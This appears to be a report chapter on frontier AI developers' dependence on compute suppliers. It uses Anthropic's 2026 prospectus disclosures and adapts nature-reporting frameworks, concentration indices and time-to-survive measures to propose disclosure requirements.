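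Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is a good test of how much a developer discloses about this supply chain, because securities law gave the company strong reasons to mention any serious weakness. Anthropic names TSMC and writes that most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan. The Tribune's *Anthropic warns TSMC disruptions could hit AI chip supply, threaten business* quotes the company's warning that factories elsewhere "may not produce adequate compute to materially reduce these concentration risks" in the foreseeable future. TSMC has already failed at times to meet demand, leaving Anthropic without enough chips on time. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, adds that Anthropic says it depends on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia.

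Anthropic also discloses that most of its data centres are in the United States and that if a major site failed, the others might not be able to take over its work, according to UDN's *Anthropic上市文件近百頁談風險 從台積電供應到AI威脅人類生存*, a Taiwanese report on the filing. Anthropic adds that local opposition to large data centres has become better organised.

Electricity gets less detail. Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, to bring new generation online and to use less power at peak times, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The company is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres. The rules for connecting new sites may also change, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to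 justify or reform their rules for large electricity users.

The main gap is in physical quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) points out that Anthropic names its four families of chips but gives neither the share of each nor its capacity in gigawatts, the usual measure of a data centre's size. Readers have only dollar amounts, which can mislead. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon is $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year on average. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, are worth up to $120.5 billion, a similar total, but they run only into 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. The totals therefore don't show whether Anthropic will depend much more on SpaceXAI than on Amazon in 2027 or will spend far more than the minimum with Amazon.

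### Why the reported totals differ

Newspapers have put Anthropic's commitments at about $450 billion, $518 billion and $800 billion. Each figure is roughly right for the commitments it includes. The table compares the September draft of the prospectus, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), with the public version of 26 October, as Tom's Hardware summarised it. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

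| Supplier | September draft | October filing | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only on default |
| Google | At least 111.1 | At least 114.5 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | At least 110.0 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | At least 44.9 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
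| SpaceXAI | Up to 84.5 | Up to 120.5 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | Over 20 | Over 20 | Only after a serious breach, but no fixed amount |
| Nscale | Not in the total | Up to 44.6 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Not in the total | About 41.3 | Partly |
| More Google-designed chips, 2028–2031 | Not in the total | 125–150 (estimate) | Not stated |
| Sum | About 518 | About 782–807 | |

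The six amounts in the September column add up to $518.2 billion, which matches Reuters' figure in the CNA report. Without SpaceXAI and AMD, the sum is $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the total. This matches Anthropic's statement that about 80 per cent was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

The $450 billion figure is approximate, comes from The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, and covers only cloud contracts. It includes Nscale and Lambda but leaves out the Broadcom leases. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) does the same kind of calculation from the October filing and gets at least $475 billion. The figure of about $800 billion adds everything together, including leases, an estimate for chips that will arrive from 2028, and the full value of contracts that Anthropic can cancel.

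Anthropic did not publish the total of its contractual obligations until a week after the public filing. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that the table of these obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, five amendments and the October version. On 2 November Anthropic filled in the total, $895.4 billion. It also raised its minimum commitment to Google to $121.3 billion, which brought the combined minimum for the three big clouds to $276.2 billion, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

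A further amendment on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due within 12 months of 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts, such as the one with AMD. Including those payments, the total is a little over $1 trillion.

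The official total is larger than the press totals partly because it covers contracts that the press did not list. With the higher figure for Google, the named contracts with a stated minimum, maximum or rent add up to about $644 billion. That leaves about $250 billion of the $895.4 billion unexplained, or more if the total excludes payments that Anthropic could avoid by cancelling. Some of it is probably interest on leases. Some may be for a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the site and the power while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. UA.News mentions a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion in connection with the programme. A short reconciliation from Anthropic would have explained the difference.

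### What a commitment reveals about dependence

A table of obligations lists what a company owes, which is different from what it would lose if a supplier left. The SpaceXAI contracts show the difference. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. For Anthropic's finances this is a relief, since leaving would cost about three months of fees:

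3 × $3.1 billion = $9.3 billion

That is less than a tenth of the headline amount. But SpaceXAI could also switch off a large part of Anthropic's capacity on three months' notice. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Replacement capacity ordered on the day of the notice might therefore arrive 9 to 15 months after the old capacity was switched off.

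Anthropic could fill some of the gap with short-term capacity. It recently bought $5 billion worth when demand exceeded its supply, but it paid much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. In a general shortage, there might be none to buy.

By contrast, neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases except on default, so Anthropic has a secure supply but a very large bill. Its customers, however, can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Dario Amodei says Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Investors would learn more if Anthropic published that scenario.

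### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell its models to their own cloud customers, and compete with it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), their marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in the company and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models.

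The ownership ties have since spread further up the supply chain. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of stock in a private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

It's hard to say whether this makes Anthropic safer. At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, so neither would gain much by ruining the company. But in a shortage, a cloud company would have to divide scarce chips among Anthropic, its other customers and its own models, and it could leave Anthropic short without ruining it. A contract might set who gets priority, but the press accounts of the filing don't mention such a term.

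Deals for Google-designed chips make up $401 billion to $426 billion of the total in the table, just over half, although Broadcom supplies many of the chips. Broadcom also guarantees some of the debt behind these deals. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

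Suppose that $40 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom then pays

0.725 × $40 billion − $20 billion = $9 billion

and the lenders lose the other $11 billion. The sale price could well be low, because fewer companies can use Google's chips than Nvidia's. Broadcom therefore depends on Anthropic too, and one developer's failure could damage its supplier and the supplier's other customers.

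### What OpenAI and the compute suppliers disclose

Outsiders first learned the price of one of Anthropic's largest contracts from the supplier, SpaceX. The companies gave no price when they announced the deal on 6 May 2026. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Aesop Academy (2026). It also disclosed the site, Colossus 1 near Memphis, and the 90-day exit. By October the companies had expanded the deal to the $3.1 billion a month reported in Anthropic's filing. A supplier has to tell its investors about a customer this important, so outsiders can use its reports to check what the developer says.

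OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, and it discloses far less about its contract terms than Anthropic now does. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors calculates that OpenAI paid about 81 per cent of its cost of revenue (what it spends to serve customers) to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. Microsoft told its shareholders in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue, or roughly $280 billion. These figures show that each company depends heavily on the other, but not how much capacity OpenAI could replace or how quickly.

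### Reporting compute to governments

The United States once planned to collect some of this information directly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies would report their plans to train any model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, along with their security measures and safety test results. Anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster would report its location and total computing power.

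The order set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 at its peak, so the threshold corresponds to

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Amazon's Project Rainier, which runs Anthropic's models, would have passed the threshold. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reports that the project's million Trainium 2 chips in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi could perform 1.3 × 10^21 operations a second, 13 times the threshold. If Amazon had divided the chips evenly between the states, each state's share would still have been more than four times the threshold. Nobody had reported the Pennsylvania site before Albergotti, who learned of it from an unnamed source. The government would have received its location routinely.

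In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report quarterly under President Biden's executive order on AI, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal rule has replaced it. The European Union still requires developers to document the compute and energy they used to train a general-purpose model and to give that information to its AI Office on request.

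The American plan was meant to tell the government who could train a dangerous model and where, so even if it had survived, it would have left most of the supply chain unreported. Amazon would have reported Rainier's location but not which foundry made the chips, and Anthropic would have reported its training run but not what it would do if Amazon withdrew. The reports would still have been valuable, because a government that knows where the large clusters are can work out which ones share a grid or a storm-prone region.

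### The June 2026 suspension

Developers are also suppliers to their own customers. In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's model Fable 5, citing security concerns. Export restrictions normally limit what foreigners can use, but Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including those in the United States. According to Hindustan Times, it restored them several weeks later, in early July, after reworking the safeguards and agreeing to work more closely with the government on pre-release testing.

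A company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to it because of a dispute between its supplier and a government, not because a chip, data centre or power line had failed. A second cloud account would not have helped, since the model was unavailable everywhere. Customers could presumably have moved to another Anthropic model or a competitor's, but switching takes time because software that works well with one model may need to be changed and retested for another.

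The case also shows that an inventory of equipment isn't enough, because an outage lasting weeks can begin with a legal order, a safety problem or a political quarrel. The Trump administration had already moved, early in 2026, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions about parts of the dispute. In the prospectus, the company warns that governments have restricted its models and may do so again. Customers would also want to know how much notice they'd get and whether the company would keep an older model running for them.

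### Items a framework could ask for

Anthropic's filing shows that a developer can disclose large parts of its supply arrangements when it has a reason to. Most of the missing facts are things that a well-run company would already know. A framework could ask each developer for the following, once a year and after any major change:

1. The name of every supplier that provides more than 10 per cent of its computing capacity, with the supplier's share of that capacity. Dollar amounts alone are not enough.
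2. The foundry, packaging company and memory makers behind each type of chip it uses, and the country where each works. If one foundry makes all the chips, the developer should say so in plain words.
3. The end date of each major contract, the notice that each side must give, and who gets capacity first in a shortage.
4. A table that separates minimum payments, contracts it can cancel, and estimates, and that reconciles them with the total in its accounts.
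5. How much of the capacity it expects in the next two years is under contract, how much is under construction, and when each site will have power. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted exactly these facts from the prospectus, along with the financial cost of late delivery.
6. The grid that serves each large site, any backup generation, and any promise to cut consumption at peak times. Leased sites should count as well as the company's own.
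7. Every major supplier's shares in the developer, its loans and guarantees, the competing products it sells, and the share of the developer's revenue that passes through it.
8. What the developer would cut first if it lost its largest supplier. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers, so outsiders can't tell whether safety research would be among the first things to go.
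9. How long it would take to replace that supplier, with the assumptions behind the estimate.
10. For each model on sale, the number of customers that rely on it for essential services such as hospitals or payment systems, the notice they would get before a suspension, and the model they could use instead.
11. Every suspension in the past three years that affected most customers of a model, including its cause and length.

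## Measuring supply-chain dependence

A developer can't report how long it would take to replace its largest supplier until it has worked out who supplies that supplier, and what would stop if one of them failed. Companies that report on their dependence on nature have a similar problem, since a food manufacturer may not know which farms grow its ingredients or which rivers water those farms. The TNFD wrote LEAP to help with this. It has four phases (locate, evaluate, assess, prepare) with four components each, and most of the components work for chips and electricity with little change. The measurements are harder to adapt, so a developer has to borrow them from competition policy, financial supervision and car manufacturing.

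### LEAP, rewritten for compute

In the UN Sustainable Stock Exchanges guide, a small internal team carries out LEAP with a senior manager's support. The team first writes a working hypothesis about where the company's important dependencies are, agrees on a budget, and defines short, medium and long term. A developer's hypothesis might be that losing its foundry would stop its growth within months but leave its current service running. At the end, the team checks whether the hypothesis was right and adjusts the next assessment.

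The table paraphrases the 16 components and gives a version of each for compute.

| Component | For nature | For a developer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Map the business and its value chain by sector and place | List suppliers by tier, with the sites of foundries, packaging plants, data centres and power plants |
| L2 | Screen for activities with moderate or high dependencies and impacts | Mark the inputs without which training or customer service would slow down or stop |
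| L3 | Identify the ecosystems these activities touch | Identify the foundry, grid and country behind each marked input |
| L4 | Find the activities in ecologically sensitive places | Find the chokepoints, where one or very few suppliers have no quick substitute |
| E1 | List natural assets, the services they provide and the pressures on them | List what each supplier provides, such as computing time, memory or electricity |
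| E2 | Trace how the business depends on each service and affects nature | Trace each path from foundry to chip to cloud to model |
| E3 | Measure the dependencies and impacts | Measure concentration and substitutability |
| E4 | Decide which impacts are material | Decide which outages would seriously harm customers or the public |
| A1 | Identify the resulting risks and opportunities | Describe how each supplier could fail, from a fire to an export ban |
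| A2 | Adjust existing risk management | Add lower-tier suppliers to the company's continuity plans |
| A3 | Rank the risks by size and likelihood | Compare how long each failure would last with how long the company could cope |
| A4 | Decide which risks are financially material | Estimate the effect on revenue, costs and planned models |
| P1 | Agree on a strategy and resources | Choose a second source, a stock of chips or reserved capacity, or accept the risk |
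| P2 | Set targets | Set a date by which the company could survive a longer outage |
| P3 | Report in line with the TNFD's recommendations | Report on each item in the framework |
| P4 | Decide how and where to publish | Decide which readers get which details |

The order isn't strict. A developer that discovers in E2 that two of its cloud providers rent space from the same data-centre owner would then correct the map it drew in L1.

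Companies that report only to investors can skip E4. A frontier developer that did so could describe an outage only as lost revenue, without considering the hospitals that relied on its models.

The TNFD accepts that companies can't always trace a supply chain to its end. It suggests starting "deep and narrow", with a few highly material issues, and broadening the work in later years. A developer could, for example, trace its most important chip back to the machines and chemicals used to make it. It would learn more from this than from a complete list of its direct suppliers, which it already knows.

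LEAP is likely to stay in use for nature reporting. In May 2026, ISSB staff recommended that the board note how LEAP may help companies identify nature-related risks.

### Screening with ENCORE

Companies that report on nature can do the screening in L2 with ENCORE, an online database built by the non-profit Global Canopy and two UN environment bodies. Bekker, Arriaga and colleagues describe the 2024 version of the database in *ENCORE*. It covers 271 economic activities, from growing rice to making plastics. To produce it, the developers reviewed more than 1,600 sources, consulted 78 industry experts and assessed over 15,000 links between activities, ecosystem services and pressures on nature.

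Users can look up how much an activity depends on each of 25 ecosystem services, rated from very low to very high. African Natural Capital Alliance's *Materiality of potential dependencies* describes two tests for these ratings. The first is how much of the production process would still work if the service failed. The loss is moderate if production can continue only with important changes, such as running more slowly or using substitutes, and severe if production stops. The second is the financial loss, which is severe if it could threaten the company's survival.

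The database can reveal indirect dependence on nature. *ENCORE Insights Country Dashboard Methodology* (Wilson and Postel-Vinay, 2025) traces a car's supply chain back to microchip factories, which need abundant and extremely pure water. Forests and other vegetation help to supply that water, so a carmaker depends on them even if it has never bought a chip directly. Frontier developers also rely on microchips, so they share this dependence.

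ENCORE's ratings describe a typical activity worldwide. Wilson and Postel-Vinay point out that a sector gets the same rating for flood protection everywhere, although real exposure to floods is highly local. They also warn against comparing ratings across services, so a "high" for water and a "high" for pollination don't mean equal dependence. Bekker and colleagues present ENCORE as a screening tool that companies should supplement with other data before making decisions.

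Frontier developers could build a similar database for compute, with ratings for inputs such as memory, packaging and lithography machines. It would save each company from repeating the same basic research. But there are so few frontier developers that an average might not describe any of them accurately, and each would have to replace the shared ratings with its own before reporting.

Ratings for compute would also need to include the length of the disruption, since losing the foundry would count as a limited loss after one day and probably a severe one after a year.

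Wilson and Postel-Vinay trace dependencies through whole economies by combining ENCORE with a model of world trade in which every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions and so can't substitute one for another. For compute, this assumption would exaggerate the damage from losing one chip designer if the developer can move work to another designer's chips. It is more accurate for the loss of a foundry, at least in the first year, because moving a design to another foundry takes so long.

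### Concentration

Competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier gives 100², or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Since 2023, US authorities have treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A developer can apply the same formula to its own purchases, preferably using each supplier's share of computing capacity rather than of spending.

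Take an invented developer that gets 45 per cent of its compute from one cloud, 35 per cent from another and 20 per cent from a third:

45² + 35² + 20² = 2,025 + 1,225 + 400 = 3,650

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration, here about 2.7. This seems reasonably diversified. But if all three clouds use chips from one foundry, that foundry's share is 100 per cent, and the index one step further back is 10,000. If the cloud with 35 per cent moved to a second foundry, the foundry index would fall to

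65² + 35² = 5,450

while the cloud index stayed at 3,650. A developer should therefore publish an index for each layer of the supply chain. It can also calculate one for countries and for electricity grids.

A lower index isn't always better. A developer that splits its work among ten clouds has ten security systems to manage and more ways to make a mistake. The index also doesn't measure how hard a supplier would be to replace. A developer that uses three clouds can get the same score whether those clouds have plenty of empty servers or none.

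### Substitutability

Substitutability has no standard formula, but a simple one is the share of lost capacity that the developer could replace within a given time:

S(t) = R(t) ÷ L

L is the capacity it has lost, and R(t) is the replacement capacity it could be using after t months, up to a maximum of L. Suppose the largest cloud in the example withdraws, taking 45 of the developer's 100 units of compute. Other clouds could provide 20 units within three months, but the developer's software runs on only three quarters of them. It could then use 15 units, so

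S(3) = 15 ÷ 45 = 33 per cent

If it could be using 30 units after a year, S(12) would be 67 per cent. Both figures are useful because a company with good long-term alternatives could still run out of money or customers in the first three months.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) divides the generative AI supply chain into hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It proposes indicators for how critical a service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily users could replace it.

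The indicators are for authorities that supervise banks and insurers, so frontier developers appear in them as suppliers. The right-hand column adapts the indicators to developers' dependence on their own suppliers.

| Property | Indicators for financial supervisors | Version for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their providers; number of critical applications from third parties; AI services named in recovery plans and in maps of critical operations | Register of suppliers whose failure would stop training, customer service or safety monitoring |
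| Concentration | Number of services, and of critical services, that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones; providers' market shares; exposure to particular countries or regions; supply-chain dependencies that firms learn about from their providers | HHI for clouds, chip designers, foundries, memory makers, grids and countries |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of widely used services; cost and time of switching; number of competitive providers; number of firms using vertically integrated systems | S(t) after three months and a year, with the cost of switching and the share of software tied to one supplier's chips |

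If one supplier owns or controls another, the two are "closely connected", and a developer should add their shares together before squaring them. Otherwise, the index will be too low.

Financial supervisors are still at an early stage in measuring dependence on AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Many respondents collected data on AI suppliers, but few assessed which services were critical, and the Board found little evidence that any were studying substitutability in depth. Most relied on surveys of financial companies, which generally leave out the AI suppliers.

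The best public figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked financial companies to name their top providers. In 2024 the three largest cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use. That combined share is consistent with very different levels of concentration. Three providers with 25 per cent each would contribute 1,875 to the index, while shares of 65, 5 and 5 per cent would contribute 4,275. Readers would face the same uncertainty if a developer published only the combined share of its top three suppliers.

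### How long a developer could cope

Concentration and substitutability don't show when an interruption would start to hurt. David Simchi-Levi, an engineer at MIT, developed a way to measure this with colleagues and the carmaker Ford. Time to recover (TTR) is how long a failed supplier needs to get back to full output. Time to survive (TTS) is how long its customer can keep meeting demand in the meantime, using stocks and other sources. The customer has a problem if

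TTR > TTS

The comparison doesn't require estimating how likely the failure is, which is a great advantage for rare events such as the loss of a major foundry. Ford was surprised to find that some of the suppliers whose failure would have done the most damage sold it cheap parts, on which it spent relatively little. The insulating film inside an AI chip's package could be a similar case, and a developer that ranked suppliers by spending would overlook it.

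Another invented developer has a fleet of 100 units of compute and adds 10 units a month. Its only foundry stops for 12 months. Chips already in the pipeline, between the foundry and the data centre, cover the next three months of deliveries. After a year, the developer has

100 + 3 × 10 = 130 units

instead of the 220 it had planned, which is 41 per cent below plan. The existing chips keep working, so its current customers may notice nothing at first. If 1 per cent of the fleet also broke down each month and the developer couldn't replace it, the total would be about 116.

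The shortage continues after the foundry reopens. If a new chip takes three months to reach the data centre, deliveries resume in month 15, when the fleet is still at 130 units (ignoring breakdowns) and the plan calls for 250. The chips already in the pipeline delayed the shortage but did not shorten it. To make up the missing 120 units within two years, the developer would need 15 units a month instead of 10, while all the foundry's other customers are also asking for more.

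How long the developer can survive depends on what it is trying to protect. Suppose it starts with 40 units for customers and 60 for research, and customer demand grows by 8 units a month. It can move compute from research to customers until demand reaches the whole fleet:

40 + 8t = 130, so t ≈ 11 months

| Goal | Time to survive | Wait for new chips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole fleet growing as planned | 3 months | 15 months | 12 months |
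| Meet growing customer demand, if necessary by stopping research | About 11 months | 15 months | About 4 months |
| Serve customers at today's level | More than 15 months | 15 months | None |

All three rows describe the same company and the same outage. A developer that reported only the last row could truthfully claim that it would survive the loss of its foundry. It would leave out that it might have to shut down all its research, including safety research, to keep its customers. A framework should therefore require a figure for each goal.

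### Preparing a response

Once a developer knows its gap, it can compare the ways to narrow it. Suppose it keeps an additional three months of chips in a warehouse. It can then add 10 units a month until month 6, and it ends the year with 160 units, 27 per cent below plan. Alternatively, it could buy 30 per cent of its chips from a second foundry from the beginning. If that foundry kept delivering 3 units a month, the fleet would reach

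130 + 9 × 3 = 157 units

which is almost the same. In a longer outage the second foundry would be better, because a stock runs out and the foundry keeps producing. But the developer has to arrange it beforehand, since redesigning a chip for another foundry takes one to two years.

Keeping a stock of chips costs money even if nothing goes wrong. A chip with a useful life of five years loses 5 per cent of it by spending the first three months in a warehouse, and the developer has to pay for the chip three months earlier. Some developers may reasonably decide that this is too expensive. They should then report that they have accepted the risk and how long an outage they could survive.

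For P2, the developer would state its choice as a target that readers can check, such as raising its time to survive from three months to six by the end of 2028. Its report would give the index for each layer, S(t) after three months and a year, and the two times for each major chokepoint. It would also state the assumptions behind these figures. In the foundry example, the figures depend on the three-month pipeline and on the research the company is willing to give up.

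### Where the measures break down

A developer may not be able to trace its lower tiers. The Financial Stability Board notes that most financial companies depend on chip suppliers only indirectly, through cloud services, and considers this one of the hardest areas to assess. Developers that rent compute are in much the same position if the cloud company won't identify the suppliers behind its servers. Suppose a developer knows that one foundry made 70 per cent of its chips but can't trace the rest. If the other 30 per cent came from a large number of tiny foundries, the index would be barely above

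70² = 4,900

and if they came from the same foundry, it would be 10,000. The developer should publish the range. If it calculated the index from the traced chips alone it would get 10,000, and if it treated the untraced chips as coming from a single second foundry it would get 5,800. Either number would look much more certain than it is.

Several companies may also be counting on the same spare capacity. In the cloud example, the developer expected to replace 30 of its 45 lost units within a year. If the cloud that withdrew had supplied three developers equally, and all three were counting on those same 30 units, together they could replace only

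30 ÷ (3 × 45) = 22 per cent

of their losses, not 67 per cent. Each company's calculation would be correct on its own data. Only someone who sees all three reports could find the error, which is a good reason to have developers report in the same units. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities combine data from different financial companies to look for this kind of concentration, and a regulator could do the same for frontier developers.

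Finally, failures can strike together. If three suppliers each have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent

or once in 8,000 years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a single shared cause, such as an earthquake or a blockade, the chance is at least 2.5 per cent, or once in 40 years. Recovery would also take longer, because the damaged factories would all need new machines from the same few makers. A time to recover that assumes only one factory has failed would then be much too short. Developers should therefore repeat the calculation for at least one disaster that hits several suppliers in the same region, and assume that their competitors are looking for replacements at the same time.

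## How AI supply chains differ from ecological dependencies

The TNFD wrote its recommendations for companies that depend on soil, water and living things. A frontier developer can use the same headings to report its dependence on chips and electricity, but the guidance will mislead it where the two kinds of dependence differ.

The Dasgupta Review, which the economist Partha Dasgupta wrote for the British government, is the best-known account of how economies depend on nature. He treats nature as an asset, like produced capital (roads, buildings, machines) and human capital (health, knowledge, skills). According to HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a summary of the Review, produced capital per person doubled worldwide between 1992 and 2014 and human capital per person grew by about 13 per cent, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent. Dasgupta wants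 companies to disclose how they depend on nature and affect it because they have been using it up while getting it mostly for free. Chips and data centres are produced capital, which is growing fast, so disclosing dependence on them needs a different justification.

### Ownership and price

Developers buy chips or rent them from whoever owns them, and when chips run short, the price goes up. Much of nature has no owner who could charge for it. In *Nature as an Asset*, the Review's first chapter, Dasgupta shows why this matters with a condition that holds when an investor is equally happy with two assets:

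r = rᵢ + (dpᵢ/dt) ÷ pᵢ

Here r is the return on the alternative, such as a bond, rᵢ is what asset i yields in a year, and the last term is the rate at which its price pᵢ is rising. A £500,000 tract of timberland that earns £20,000 and gains £5,000 in value each year returns 5 per cent, so if bonds also pay 5 per cent, the owner has no reason to cut down all the trees and buy bonds. Nobody can make this calculation for fish in the open ocean, because pᵢ is zero. A crew that leaves fish to breed gets nothing for waiting, since another crew can catch them.

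Some of nature's services have sellers. California's almond growers rent beehives every spring, and New York City pays to protect the land around its upstate reservoirs, which has spared it the cost of a huge filtration plant. AI developers, meanwhile, rely on some things that nobody sells. Dasgupta calls institutions, public knowledge and mutual trust "enabling assets", and observes that a classroom works differently in a country at peace than in a civil war. The same is true of a chip factory, so a developer that buys wafers from TSMC also relies on peace in the Taiwan Strait, which TSMC can't sell.

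A contract price can also leave out costs to other people. Suppose a second foundry would cost a developer $1 billion a year. It would reduce the developer's expected losses by $0.6 billion and its customers' expected losses from outages by $0.8 billion. The developer would turn it down, although the total benefit of $1.4 billion exceeds the cost. Dasgupta describes the same problem for nature as a gap between the market price and the "accounting price", the value to society of one more unit. The gap is probably smaller for chips, but it gives customers and governments a reason to want the information even though every chip has an owner.

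### What outsiders can see

Both AI supply chains and ecological dependencies can be hard to observe. Supply contracts are confidential, while satellite images can show that a forest has gone. But Dasgupta stresses that many natural processes are silent and invisible, especially in soil. The nitrogen and phosphorus that pollute an estuary come from many distant farms, factories and homes. Even the number of species is uncertain, with estimates from 8 million to 20 million or more.

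AI hardware is easier to measure than ecological dependencies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips can be counted and have published specifications, and that large data centres can cover several football fields. Some data centres could still be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and overhead images don't show which models run inside.

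The more useful difference is that somebody always knows which factory made a chip, whereas it's possible that nobody knows how close a fishery is to collapse. Nature reporting therefore needs surveys and shared databases such as ENCORE, while reporting on compute mostly needs suppliers' permission. A developer can get some of that permission itself. When it next negotiates with a cloud company, it could ask for the names of the foundries and memory makers that supplied the servers' chips, and for the right to publish them.

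### What happens when demand rises

Heavy use can destroy a natural resource. A standard model of a fishery assumes that a stock of S tonnes grows each year by

rS(1 − S/K)

where K is the largest stock the water can support and r is the growth rate of a small stock. If K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 100 tonnes a year. Fishers who take 100 tonnes a year can go on for ever. If they take 110, the stock falls by only 10 tonnes in the first year and 113 in the first ten, which might look like bad luck. But a smaller stock also grows more slowly, and in the 22nd year the fish run out.

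If customers order 110 chips from a factory that can make 100, orders for ten chips wait, and the factory's owner has a reason to expand. Customers sometimes pay for the expansion directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised it another €1.4 billion for research, partly on EUV machines.

Expansion takes years, however, and in the meantime chips sold to one buyer are unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply as inelastic for this reason. The shortage can also hurt buyers outside AI. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would close its consumer brand, Crucial, to serve its larger customers after data centres' demand for memory surged. A developer's orders are therefore both a dependency and an impact on others, at least until new factories open.

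Nature doesn't always suffer from use either. Many of Europe's richest hay meadows turn into scrub if farmers stop mowing them.

### How supply stops and how it recovers

An ecosystem can seem healthy for years and then change abruptly. HM Treasury's summary warns that many ecosystems, from tropical forests to coral reefs, have passed a tipping point or could soon, and that restoring them is costly and sometimes impossible. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, expecting to reopen it in about two years, but didn't end the ban until 2024.

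Governments and companies can choose to cut off chip supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists what a government can restrict, including processors, factory equipment, specialised materials, cloud computing access and chip-design software. In late May 2025, the United States told the main suppliers of design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade deal, and sales could resume at once because nothing had been damaged. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) mentions that companies may also decline to serve particular buyers or countries.

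Scenarios for AI supply chains therefore have to contain different things from scenarios for ecological dependencies. A company that worries about drought can look at a century of rainfall records, but export bans have no such record, and the people who impose them may respond to what the company does. It is also harder to guess how long a ban will last, since it could be six weeks or twenty years.

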